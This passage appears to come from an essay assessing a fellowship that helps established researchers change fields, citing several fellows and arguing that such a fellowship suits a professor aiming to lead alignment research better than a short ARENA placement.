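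Not all eight had clearly changed fields. Suckjoon Jun, a physicist and biologist, used methods from economics to study how cells divide up scarce resources, which is closer to borrowing a technique than to changing fields. One mentor, Mark Crovella, works on language model alignment, but his fellow, Wally Fulweiler, came to him for help classifying coastal ecosystems. The foundation's account of the meeting also has no follow-up on earlier fellows, so it cannot show how many stayed in their new fields.

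The fellowship is still a better model than a reserved place on ARENA for someone who wants to lead alignment research. The NIH programme that moved doctors into research lasted at least two years, and the 2023 recommendations also support a longer commitment. ARENA could be a trial beforehand. A professor could find out in five weeks whether they liked the work and, if they did, apply for a longer placement with a better idea of which mentor to choose.
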